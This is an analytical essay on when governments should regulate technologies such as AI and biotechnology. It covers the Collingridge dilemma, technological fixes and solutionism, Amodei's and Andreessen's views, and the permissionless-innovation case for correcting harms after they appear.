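# Techno-solutionism and control before deployment: the debate over governing AI and biotechnology in advance

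## When to control a technology: before or after it is in use

Much of the dispute over how governments should regulate technology is about timing. Some people believe that new technologies can solve most human problems, and that society should let them spread and correct the harms as they appear. Others believe that a few technologies, above all advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and some biotechnologies, could do irreversible damage, so governments must set the rules before anyone uses them. Lawyers and economists use the term *ex ante* control for rules or decisions that apply before a technology is in use, such as licences, mandatory tests, moratoria and bans. They use *ex post* control for correction after use begins, when courts award damages, manufacturers recall products, agencies enforce general law or legislatures write new rules.

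### Instruments and stages

A new technology moves from research to development and then to deployment, when someone puts it to use outside the setting that produced it. If it succeeds, it then spreads. The usual control at the research stage is a moratorium, a temporary halt while experts study the danger. Biologists observed one in the 1970s on early experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Licences and mandatory tests come between development and deployment. Most countries require them for medicines and airliners, which manufacturers cannot sell without approval. Liability and recall apply after deployment, although a firm that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them beforehand.

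Other instruments can apply before or after deployment. A legislature can ban a product before anyone sells it, or half a century later. Disclosure rules, which require a developer to publish its safety tests or report accidents, can also apply at any stage. These rules do not stop anything by themselves, so their value depends on what regulators and outsiders do with the information.

"Deployment" of an AI model can mean releasing it to the public or using it inside the company, sometimes well before any release. A test that the law requires only before public release does not address harm that starts with internal use. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a single joint project to build artificial general intelligence, therefore calls for the technical teams to prepare emergency plans in case sudden risks emerge after internal deployment.

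### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Birmingham, gave the standard account of why timing is hard in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, society can still change its course but does not know enough about the harm to justify doing so. However, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

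The effects of a young technology are hard to predict because it can still take many forms, and because they depend on how firms build it into products, how many they sell and how people rearrange their lives around it. By the time the effects are visible, manufacturers, workers and customers have an interest in keeping things as they are. Collingridge thought that scale made matters worse, because long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure all make it harder to reverse a decision.

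The car is a good example, and one that Collingridge himself studied. In 1905 an officer of the Automobile Club submitted evidence to a Royal Commission on Britain's motoring laws that the public's chief complaint about cars was dust. Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* reported that he blamed the roads and recommended tar. The commission agreed that a well-made road would produce far less dust. According to Commercial Motor's *Royal conclusions*, it also proposed abolishing the 20 mph limit for light cars and setting a 12 mph limit in towns and villages and at dangerous corners and hills. These were sensible responses to the harms people could see. Nobody at the hearings could have raised photochemical smog, because the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit did not trace it to car exhaust until the 1950s. The hard, smooth roads that solved the dust problem also made cars more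 useful.

Cars became entrenched quickly. Flink (2010) writes in *Car Culture* that Americans commonly called the car a necessity by 1907, and they had registered some 458,500 motor vehicles by 1910. Roads, car parks and repair shops grew up around the cars, and *Locked into the car* (2018), from Australia's learned academies (ACOLA), identifies these as the source of technological lock-in. In the early 1960s the British report *Traffic in Towns* recorded 6,709 road deaths in a single year, 761 of them children. It also predicted that car owners would soon be a majority of the electorate and that governments would be increasingly preoccupied by their wishes. By then, anyone who wanted to restrict cars would have needed the consent of car owners.

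Leaded petrol fits the dilemma less well. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that experts warned about its likely health effects at a one-day hearing in the United States in 1925, yet the phase-out began only in the 1970s. Much of the knowledge came early, but nobody with authority acted on it. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) breaks the dilemma into separate assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and argues that each is open to question. For lead, the assumption about knowledge fails, but the problem of power remains.

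Late control does not always fail. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, says industrial countries usually acted late, as when they put millions of polluting cars on the road and then started cleaning them up. The clean-up has roughly kept pace with the growth in driving and industry. But the article counts catching up as success only if the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible loss, a condition on which much of the later debate depends.

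According to the same article, the dilemma is mild where a new technology does harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine relies on the same combustion chemistry as older ones. Nuclear power and civil aviation are harder to analyse in advance, but a small number of competent organisations run them, with layers of redundant protection and little political opposition to strict safety rules. Research is also fairly easy to control, because public funders can attach conditions or withdraw funding. The dilemma is severe where scientists have yet to discover how a technology does harm, as with chlorofluorocarbons before chemists found in the 1970s that they destroy ozone, or where the damage depends mostly on how people choose to use a versatile tool. It is also severe for loosely defined families of technology that cover many different activities, among which the article lists artificial intelligence,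 synthetic biology and nanotechnology.

The speed of technological change adds to the difficulty. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with it, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment. *The Moral Check* (2026) goes further, arguing that after-the-fact tools such as lawsuits, emergency patches and takedowns inherently come too late, partly because a takedown cannot recover the altered copies that others have already made of a model. This argument is strong for models whose files anyone can download, but weaker for a model that runs only on its owner's servers, since the owner can still switch it off.

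*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) compares two broad ways to ease the dilemma. Most programmes since Collingridge have tried to improve foresight, so that early decisions rest on better guesses. Van de Poel doubts that this goes far enough, because surprises remain and foresight tends to drift towards thrilling but improbable scenarios, such as self-copying nanorobots turning the planet into "grey goo". He proposes instead to introduce a technology gradually, as an acknowledged experiment on society, and to monitor and adjust it. Collingridge gave similar advice. He recommended keeping several options open, preferring small units with low fixed costs, and choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to find and cheap to correct. This advice assumes that the early mistakes are survivable, which people who fear advanced AI or engineered pathogens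 deny.

### Two errors and the burden of proof

Whoever decides under this kind of uncertainty can go wrong in two directions.

| | The technology is in fact safe | The technology is in fact harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulators restrict it** | False alarm: people lose benefits or wait longer for them | Regulators prevent or limit the harm |
| **Regulators allow it** | People get the benefits | Missed warning: harm builds up until someone corrects it |

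The table's terms are simple, but real cases are hard to count. The most careful count of false alarms is in Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency. They collected 88 cases that writers had called needless regulation, and counted one as a false alarm only if an authority had taken measures against a suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the activity did not pose it. Four cases qualified: the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, warning labels on saccharin, the slow approval of food irradiation, and the extra corn that the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant in 1971 against a blight that did not return. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled.

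Hansen and Tickner's evidence supports the claim that the critics' favourite examples of false alarms are mostly bad ones, which is narrower than their conclusion that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Two of the four examples that held up, the vaccinations and the corn, were mistaken responses to natural threats and restricted no technology, so they don't meet the definition in the table. But the test for a false alarm also favours their conclusion, because it demands evidence that may never exist. If a regulator keeps a product off the market, it may never be used enough to show that it is safe, and the case remains unsettled. Missed warnings are easier to document because the harm eventually shows up in people.

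The burden of proof, meaning the duty to produce the evidence, matters when the evidence is inconclusive, because whoever bears it then loses. Where the default is permission, a firm may sell until a regulator or an injured customer demonstrates harm. Under prior approval, the firm must demonstrate safety first, and strong versions of the precautionary principle would extend that duty well beyond drugs and aircraft. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* gives the nuclear industry as a model. In the United States, a reactor's designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

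The main argument for placing the burden on AI developers is that they know more about their models than any regulator does. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds this reasoning behind a series of proposals, from written safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) to markets in which developers must buy compliance services from private regulators. But Collingridge's problem applies to developers too, since they can know more than the regulator and still not know enough. The paper that recommends the reactor standard concedes that watertight safety cases for very advanced models may be impossible before anyone has trained them. If so, a strict burden on developers would in effect ban these models for the time being. A strict burden on regulators would in effect permit them, because regulators would have no data with which to meet it.

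### How much technology can solve, and when to control it

How much technology can solve and when to control it are separate questions. Arguments about AI policy often combine them, treating enthusiasm for technology and opposition to early control as one attitude, and worry about technology and support for early control as its opposite. The first question calls for a forecast of benefits, including the old hope for "technological fixes" that remove a social problem without anyone having to behave differently. The second depends on how a technology's harms would arrive, whether they are reversible, and who would notice in time. The answers are related in one way, since a person who expects large benefits will also see a false alarm as a greater loss. All four combinations of these views are still possible, and someone holds each of them, at least approximately.

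Advocates of permissionless innovation are the familiar example of optimists about technology who prefer to correct problems after it is in use. They believe people should by default be allowed to try new technologies without prior approval, unless someone shows serious harm. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who wrote about permissionless innovation at the Mercatus Center of George Mason University, suspects that the Collingridge dilemma carries a hidden implication that technologies should be controlled pre-emptively, while they are new.

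The opposite pairing appears among scholars who doubt that AI is inevitable. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by policy committees in American states, found that the committees presented AI as unavoidable and revolutionary, gave industry disproportionate weight, and hardly considered slowing or refusing its adoption. The paper points to the precautionary principle as one alternative, which puts the burden of proof on those who promote the technology.

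Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is very optimistic about AI but also wants it controlled in advance. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that most people underestimate how radical the benefits of AI could be, and that he dwells on the risks because they stand in the way of those benefits. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still wanted only limited rules while evidence accumulated. By June he was calling for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block release, after Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview had shown what frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, could do in computer hacking. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he cites the Collingridge dilemma to explain his earlier restraint: in 2023 and 2024 the shape of the danger was unclear, a detailed law would probably have missed it, and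 disclosure rules were a way to learn. The US executive order issued that June only encouraged companies to share models voluntarily with government auditors before release, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Amodei has an interest in the details of the law he proposes because his company sells the kind of model it would cover, but this does not change his position on the two questions.

Collingridge comes closest to combining distrust of technology with a preference for correcting it after the fact. He considered technical experts too optimistic and too close to the large organisations that commission their work, and he wanted trial and error in small steps, with a veto for the affected groups. But he does not fit this position perfectly. As Genus and Stirling emphasise, he also thought society should avoid decisions it cannot take in small steps, and someone has to identify those decisions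 beforehand.

| | Control mainly before use | Correct mainly after use begins |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects technology to solve a great deal** | Amodei, on frontier AI | Thierer and other advocates of permissionless innovation |
| **Doubts that technology is the answer** | Critics of AI's inevitability, as in *Regulating AI* | Collingridge, for technologies that allow small steps |

A person can also give different answers for different technologies. For medicines that AI may help to discover, Amodei worries more that regulators will slow progress than that they will miss a danger. New drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the American and European approval process, and he wants the agencies to set standards now for accepting AI simulations in place of some of the tests. His estimate of what technology can do is the same in both cases, but he expects AI to produce new kinds of danger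 very quickly, with no prior experience to draw on, while he expects AI-designed drugs to be safer and more predictable than the ones the approval process was built for.

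## The belief that technology can solve human problems

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "technological fix" in the mid-1960s. The American government had built the atomic bomb and was preparing to send astronauts to the moon, and President Johnson now wanted its scientists to work on poverty, decaying cities and race relations. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Weinberg asked how many of these problems an invention could remove "without requiring a change in the individual's social attitudes", or at least make easier to solve.

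Weinberg reasoned that a social problem exists because many people behave in ways that harm society, so the usual remedy is to persuade or force each of them to behave differently. A technical project needs far fewer decisions. In a lecture earlier that year, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), he pointed out that President Kennedy had decided almost alone to send a man to the moon. It is also easy to tell whether a technical project has worked, for example by seeing whether a hydrogen bomb explodes.

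### Weinberg's examples and their limits

Weinberg's first example was poverty. Marxists wanted to redistribute goods, but mass production had made so many that even an unfair distribution left enough to go around. He admitted this fix had taken a hundred years. His second example was war. The hydrogen bomb had made leaders more cautious but no kinder, and he thought it had done more for peace than the great religious teachers.

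Weinberg expected the intrauterine device (IUD) to be the most important new technological fix, because a woman has to accept it only once but has to remember a pill every day. India was supplying five million IUDs a year and hoped to cut annual births from 20 million to 13 million. But Weinberg also liked the idea of paying women a flat fee to accept the device. He considered incentives to change behaviour a form of social engineering, so even this fix needed some social engineering.

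Weinberg worked out the case for desalination in more detail. Getting a thousand gallons of fresh water from the sea takes at least 3 kilowatt-hours of energy, which would cost about half a cent with power from a very large reactor. Cities such as Los Angeles were paying 20 to 25 cents for the same amount of water. That left roughly 19 cents for the stills, the pipes and the energy that a real plant wastes. Weinberg had "little doubt" that huge nuclear plants would line the world's dry coasts within ten to twenty years. Large desalination plants now supply cities in Israel and the Gulf, but hardly any run on nuclear power.

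Weinberg admitted that technological fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they hold only until something disturbs them, and that they often replace one social problem with another. He concluded that technology would never replace social engineering, although it could give reformers more options and more time. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, nevertheless finds a hint in the 1966 article that engineers could eventually replace social scientists, and perhaps lawmakers and religious leaders too. Weinberg was cautious when he wrote for social scientists but much more hopeful when he spoke to engineering graduates.

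### Who uses the word "solutionism"

"Solutionism" began as an insult and mostly remains one. Evgeny Morozov popularized the term in his book *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). In an excerpt in Policy Options, he calls it "unabashedly pejorative" and says he borrowed it from architecture and urban planning. He told Natasha Dow Schüll, in *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, that he came across the word when the book was nearly finished. Until then he had been writing about the "silicon mentality", a less catchy phrase.

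Morozov thinks a technological fix can work and still do damage, because the people who designed it misunderstood the problem or invented one. The usual objection is that such fixes don't work on complicated problems. Inefficiency and ambiguity in politics, for instance, may be useful. His main example is online education. Start-ups such as Coursera could teach facts to hundreds of thousands of students and have them grade each other's work. But if education means learning to think critically, this solves a different problem. College administrators who want more graduates per dollar may adopt it anyway and lose interest in harder reforms.

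This is a good argument against letting engineers define the problem, but people now apply the word "solutionism" to cases the argument doesn't cover. Nobody disputes that malaria, for example, is a problem. Morozov says that many of the problems solutionists work on are real and urgent, and he conceded to Schüll that solutionism is part of how people normally solve problems. He also told her that he keeps his phone and internet cable in a safe with a timed lock so that he can write, along with the screwdrivers he could use to open it. When she asked whether this was a technological solution of the kind he attacks, he more or less agreed.

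Other critics use "solutionism" more broadly. World Wide Words' *Solutionism* notes that Morozov's usage is deeply derogatory, and defines it as the mistaken belief that technology can solve all our problems. Two scholars writing in The Conversation treat the word as another name for techno-optimism. In the subtitle of *Le solutionnisme technologique*, his 2025 study for the think tank Ifri, the French researcher Benjamin Pajot asks whether solutionism offers false solutions to real problems.

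A few people accept the label "solutionist", but hardly anyone accepts it in Morozov's sense. The best-known self-described solutionist is Jason Crawford, who runs the website The Roots of Progress. In his essay *Why I'm a proud solutionist*, he urges people to be "neither optimists nor pessimists, but solutionists". He means people who admit that a problem is serious and then try to solve it, which is compatible with most of what Morozov says. Crawford's model is the chemist William Crookes, who warned in 1898 that Britain could run out of food because the world was using up its natural nitrogen fertiliser. Crookes was right about the danger, and chemists then learned to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air.

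### Andreessen and Amodei

Marc Andreessen comes closest to holding the view that the critics describe. He co-founded Netscape and now runs a venture capital firm that invests in AI. In October 2023 he published a roughly 5,000-word "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reported that he thinks medicine is in the "stone age" compared with what people and AI could achieve together. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen* reproduces the passage that attracted most attention, in which he says that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that preventing the AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder". He lists the precautionary principle and "existential risk" among the ideas he considers enemies.

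Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* appeared a year later and is just as hopeful about medicine. Its central forecast, quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), is that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Amodei assumes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

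Unlike Andreessen, Amodei asks what would hold such a system back. He borrows the economist's idea of marginal returns: an air force with no spare planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and likewise extra intelligence is useless where something else is scarce. He lists five such limits:

- the speed of the physical world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace
- missing data
- systems too chaotic for anyone to predict
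- human constraints, such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics

He still expects a great deal from biology because a few discoveries each decade, such as gene editing and genome sequencing, have driven much of its progress, and he thinks more talent could have produced them sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

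### The argument in premises

Neither man sets out his case as a formal argument, but the case for leaving technology alone usually has this structure:

1. Technology has caused most of the gains in human welfare.
2. The problems that remain are of the same kind.
3. Delay therefore costs lives.
4. So governments should not restrain the development of technology.

The evidence for the first premise is strong for health and material comfort. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, and synthetic fertiliser feeds a large share of the world. It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to technology. Preventing measles requires both a vaccine and someone to deliver it, so it makes little sense to ask which of them caused most of the gain. A weaker but safer premise is that most of the gains would have been impossible without new technology.

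It also matters who gained. Jasanoff (2021), in *The Dangerous Appeal of Tech*, discusses what the inventions of the Industrial Revolution did to Bengal's textile industry. Woodhouse and Sarewitz (2007), in *Science policies for reducing societal inequities*, ask whether new technology in an unequal society tends to benefit the already rich and powerful, and find plausible examples in military and medical research. Agar, Whatley and Weijers (2024), in *How to Think about Progress*, add that even real breakthroughs may improve well-being less than people expect. These are reasons to use the word "welfare" carefully, but none shows that people would be better off without the technology.

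Defenders reply that critics undercount the successes. Once technology solves a problem, they argue, people stop thinking of it as a social problem. Few people now worry about nitrogen shortages, so the "social problems" that remain at any time are the ones technology has not yet solved. Covid-19 is a recent example. In *Tech can fix most of our problems (if we let it)*, on the blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith describes how Americans fought over masks, lockdowns and school closures, and died in their hundreds of thousands, until scientists made vaccines. *Three Cheers for Solutionism?* (2020) adds that political solutions don't look very promising in a country where wearing a mask has become a partisan issue.

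I find the point about undercounting persuasive, but people forget failures too.

By Weinberg's account, the American government spent about a billion dollars on a nuclear-powered aircraft before finding that the project was too difficult. The pandemic also provides evidence for both sides. Jasanoff contrasts the subsidies for vaccine manufacturers with what she sees as decades of underinvestment in nursing homes and care for the elderly, which vaccines do not fix.

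### Which problems have a technological fix

The second premise is the weakest of the three, because problems differ in how well they suit a technological fix. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed a way to tell them apart in *Nature* in 2008. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, and ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* both summarise their rules:

1. The technology must largely embody the cause and effect that connect the problem to its solution.
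2. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to make a decisive difference when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson compare vaccinating children with teaching them to read. A vaccine works almost entirely inside the body, so it succeeds even in what they call America's "notoriously dysfunctional" health care system. Its effects are hard to dispute, which helps doctors, schools, insurers and regulators cooperate despite persistent opposition. Researchers have also had a basic technology to improve for more than two centuries, since trial and error guided by folk wisdom produced the first vaccine.

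Teaching children to read has none of these advantages. The best method depends on the child, the teacher and the school, and no method has won lasting acceptance. Sarewitz and Nelson find no compelling evidence that teaching has become more effective, even over a century. They don't oppose research on such problems, but they say nobody should advertise it as likely to solve them in the short or medium term.

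The rules are harder to apply to new cases. Sarewitz and Nelson concluded that climate research should concentrate on capturing carbon dioxide from the air rather than on low-carbon energy. Since then the price of solar panels has fallen by more than 90%, while air capture still removes a negligible share of emissions. The rules may still be sound, since a solar cell is also a standard core that engineers can keep improving, but Sarewitz and Nelson misjudged which technology fitted them best. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) treat the rules as a way to screen technologies within a longer selection process, which seems about right.

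Mathematics fits the rules almost perfectly, and AI has advanced very quickly there. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students, enough for a gold medal. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A correct proof is the whole solution, and nobody has to change their behaviour for it to hold. Two of Amodei's limits, the slow physical world and the shortage of data, hardly apply. For the same reasons, success in mathematics is weak evidence about problems that depend on experiments or on other people.

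Medicine falls in between. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* on a Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening in about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. The AI improved an established technique, in line with the third rule. But a scan helps a woman only if good treatment follows. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, though this difference could have been due to chance. It will take longer to learn whether fewer women die.

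| Problem | Does the technology do most of the work? | Can people agree on whether it worked? | Is there a standard core to improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing infectious disease by vaccination | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching children to read | No | Often not | No |
| Proving a conjecture | Yes | Yes, a computer can check | Yes |
| Detecting breast cancer | Partly, since treatment must follow | Yes for detection, more slowly for deaths | Yes |
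| Preventing war with hydrogen bombs | No, it depends on what leaders fear | No, nobody can count the wars that didn't happen | Yes |

Sarewitz and Nelson made the judgements on vaccination and reading, and the other judgements apply their rules to the remaining cases. A problem can move from one group to another. Weinberg hoped in 1966 that cheap computers would improve elementary teaching without better teachers, and an AI tutor that reliably taught most children to read would give researchers the standard core they have lacked. Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of its limits over time, for instance by replacing animal experiments with faster methods. The second premise may therefore come to hold for more problems, but it does not hold for all the remaining ones now, and better technology alone will not settle disputes over what people want from a school or a government.

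### The cost of delay and the missing premise

The third premise is correct for a technology that works. If a treatment would save 100,000 people a year, a needless two-year delay leads to 200,000 preventable deaths. Amodei and many others think that clinical trial rules cause some needless delay. Andreessen's claim that *any* deceleration of AI will lead to deaths goes much further. Slowing AI delays a cure only if AI progress is the bottleneck, rather than a long trial or hospitals' inability to afford the cure. A pause on one kind of model also need not affect the others. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a deceleration of AI in science and medicine.

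Calling delay "a form of murder" adds a moral claim that Andreessen does not defend. Most people distinguish between killing someone and failing to develop something that would have saved them. Even someone who rejects that distinction has to count the lives AI could save and also the lives it could end, a question raised in the same Fortune article.

This is where the argument has a gap. Suppose that a technology would save *B* lives a year and that a restriction delays it by *T* years. Suppose also that a disaster with the technology would kill *H* people, and that the restriction lowers the probability of that disaster by *q*. Counting only lives, the restriction is worth its cost if

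*q* × *H* > *B* × *T*

In a hypothetical case where a one-year delay causes a million deaths and the disaster would kill a billion people, the restriction prevents as many deaths as it causes, on average, if it lowers the probability of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. All three premises of the argument are about the harm from delay. To conclude that governments should not restrain a technology, one must also believe that disaster is very unlikely, that it would be limited in scale, or that restrictions would do little to prevent it.

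People who accept much of the optimists' case can still reject its conclusion. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84 per cent of the statements in Andreessen's manifesto, but objected to accelerating AI because of the existential risk. Amodei expects larger benefits from AI than almost anyone, but still wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published four months before the manifesto, calls the fear of AI a moral panic and argues that software has no evolved drive to survive or to kill. Advocates of permissionless innovation assume that society can usually correct harms as they appear, while supporters of defensive acceleration want to reduce the danger by building protective technologies faster. Past gains in welfare aren't evidence for any of these claims, so each needs its own support.

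Weinberg's example of the hydrogen bomb has the same gap. He counted the bomb as a fix because it made a large war less likely, but if deterrence failed, the war would be far worse than any before it. He saw the difficulty and proposed two further technological fixes: civil defence to make the peace more stable, and cheap nuclear energy to reduce the inequality between rich and poor countries.

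## Permissionless innovation: the case for regulating after the fact

Advocates of permissionless innovation claim that people usually learn to cope with a technology's harms, mostly by using it. They need this claim because large benefits don't by themselves show that governments should leave a technology alone. Nobody seems to know who coined the phrase "permissionless innovation". People sometimes credit Grace Hopper, a computer scientist and US Navy rear admiral, who said that it was easier to ask forgiveness than to get permission. But Adam Thierer, the idea's best-known defender, found no sign that she ever used the phrase, as he explains in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), a talk he posted on the policy blog Technology Liberation Front.

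### What the principle says

Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, starts from what he calls the permission question: must inventors get officials' blessing before they develop and deploy something new? His answer is no, unless someone can make "a compelling case" that the invention will seriously harm society. People can deal with any other problems later. In the 2017 talk he broke the idea into five claims:

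1. Innovation does more than anything else to determine human well-being in the long run.
2. People learn from trial and error, and they adapt.
3. Restrictions should be a last resort.
4. Regulators should act on evidence of concrete potential harm and ignore worst-case hypotheticals.
5. Where government must step in, flexible responses after the fact are almost always better than rigid rules beforehand.

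Thierer would keep liability suits, product recalls and consumer protection law, and he relies heavily on "soft law", meaning non-binding codes of conduct and negotiated best practices. He admits that there is no widely shared definition of technological harm. This is a bigger problem for him than he acknowledges, because his principle makes an exception for serious harm. Someone who considers a loss of privacy serious will find many compelling cases for restriction.

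Thierer often describes the principle as a presumption of innocence. *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, from the R Street Institute, the think tank where he now works, says that precaution treats algorithms as guilty until proven innocent, a standard most people consider unfair when applied to individuals. But courts presume innocence because they think it worse to jail an innocent person than to free a guilty one. The two sides disagree about whether it is worse to restrict a safe technology or to allow a harmful one, and the answer may differ between a taxi app and a virus.

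In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer treats permissionless innovation, the "proactionary principle" and the "innovation principle" as names for one idea. They overlap, but they require different things of a government.

The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle, which would protect the freedom to innovate "while thinking and planning intelligently for collateral effects". Thierer, by contrast, would mostly wait for evidence of such effects. In *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska develop the principle in a direction few libertarians would like. They want the state to encourage people to take part in risky research and to compensate those the research harms.

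The innovation principle in European Union policy is much more modest. The European Risk Forum, a business lobby group, proposed it in 2013, and the EU's member governments endorsed it in 2016. Under it, officials should assess how a proposed policy would affect innovation. It doesn't shift the burden of proof or rule out licences, and it operates alongside the precautionary principle, which is part of the EU treaties. Thierer quotes an American version, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, that is closer to his own view. Under that version, governments should encourage innovation on the grounds that most innovations are beneficial and carry little risk.

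### What regulators can know in advance

Thierer expects officials who write AI rules in advance to restrict products over problems that never develop. He also expects them to miss other harms, because developers keep changing their systems and many faults appear only in use. Collingridge agreed that a technology's effects are hard to foresee, but he worried more about what happens while everyone waits to learn them.

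A recent American episode supports Thierer, since it seems to show that a government can start blocking products before it has decided what to require of them. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had been the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued that the voluntary testing programme in the June 2026 executive order was in practice a licensing system. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Ball complained in Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew how to qualify for a licence. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the government still had not published its framework.

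But requiring prior approval also helps regulators learn. Drug companies run controlled trials largely because they can't sell a medicine without them, and a doctor who sees one patient recover often can't tell whether the drug was responsible. Between 1938 and 1962, the US Food and Drug Administration checked new drugs for safety but not for effectiveness. It later reviewed 3,443 of these products and by 1984 had found 1,051 of them ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of them for years without establishing whether they worked. So regulators' ignorance is a good reason not to write detailed rules too early, but not to oppose a duty to test.

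### Trial and error

Thierer takes much of his theory from Aaron Wildavsky, a Berkeley political scientist whose *Searching for Safety* (1988) distinguished anticipation from resilience. Anticipation is "a mode of control by a central mind", meant to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear. *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007), a blog post by marhar that reprints a passage from Reason magazine, includes Wildavsky's example from medicine, in which banning a drug is anticipation and an innovative biomedical industry is a source of resilience.

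Wildavsky thought resilience was usually better for several reasons. A precaution against one danger is useless if a different one arrives, while wealth and knowledge help against most dangers. Precautions can also backfire. In an example of his given by the reference site Contemporary Thinkers, a ban on slightly toxic chemicals with a long record of use may lead manufacturers to replace them with chemicals they know much less about. Regulation also costs money that people could have spent on better food or medical care. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* concludes from this that a safety rule should save more people than it kills.

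The favourite historical examples are transport and the internet. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer says that a strict precautionary principle would have banned planes, trains and cars, and that only constant trial and error made them safe. Federmann Cyber Security Center's *Permissionless Innovation* quotes Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, who credits permissionless innovation with "extraordinary internet-based economic growth".

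These examples support Thierer's side less clearly than they seem to. The United States began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft in 1926, partly because manufacturers hoped it would reassure passengers. Flying then became much safer as investigators studied each crash and regulators added the lessons to the rules for approving new aircraft, so trial and error worked through prior approval. Software is unusually favourable to Thierer's side because a programmer can often correct a mistake for every user within hours, whereas nobody can correct a drug that patients have already taken.

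Four days after the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania broke down in March 1979, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, defended his recent article's claim that "no risk is the highest risk of all". He argued that the accident did not refute it, since accidents only show that risk is part of life. The industry did learn a great deal from the accident, but it could do so with bearable harm because engineers had anticipated an accident and included a containment building, which kept most of the radioactive material inside.

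Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, found resilience and conventional risk analysis about equally suitable for such threats, although resilience is commonly believed to suit them better. He reasoned that people nearly always know something about a threat and that both methods can use this knowledge. Whether Wildavsky's preference for resilience is justified therefore depends on what people know about a particular danger and whether they could recover from it.

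### The victims of delay

Officials who approve drugs have a reason to be too cautious. If they approve a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and their families may testify at a hearing, but patients who die waiting for a good drug usually never learn that it would have saved them. The same reasoning applies to less dramatic products. Thierer cites the FDA's 2013 order to the genetic testing company 23andMe to stop marketing health information with its $99 home kit.

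The best-known attempt to count these losses is by the economist Sam Peltzman. Before 1962, American manufacturers had to show that a new drug was safe, and they could sell it if the FDA did not object within a set period. Congress then also required them to show that the drug worked and to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman used data from before the change to model how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it. His model predicted roughly 41 a year, about as many as before. The actual average from 1963 to 1970 was about 16.

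Peltzman then used demand for the new drugs that did reach the market to estimate what the missing ones would have been worth to patients. From this he subtracted the money patients no longer wasted on useless drugs. He reasoned that doctors would gradually abandon drugs that didn't work, so if the old system had let many of them onto the market, sales of drugs from before 1962 should have fallen faster than sales of later ones. He found little difference. He concluded that, overall, the law cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases.

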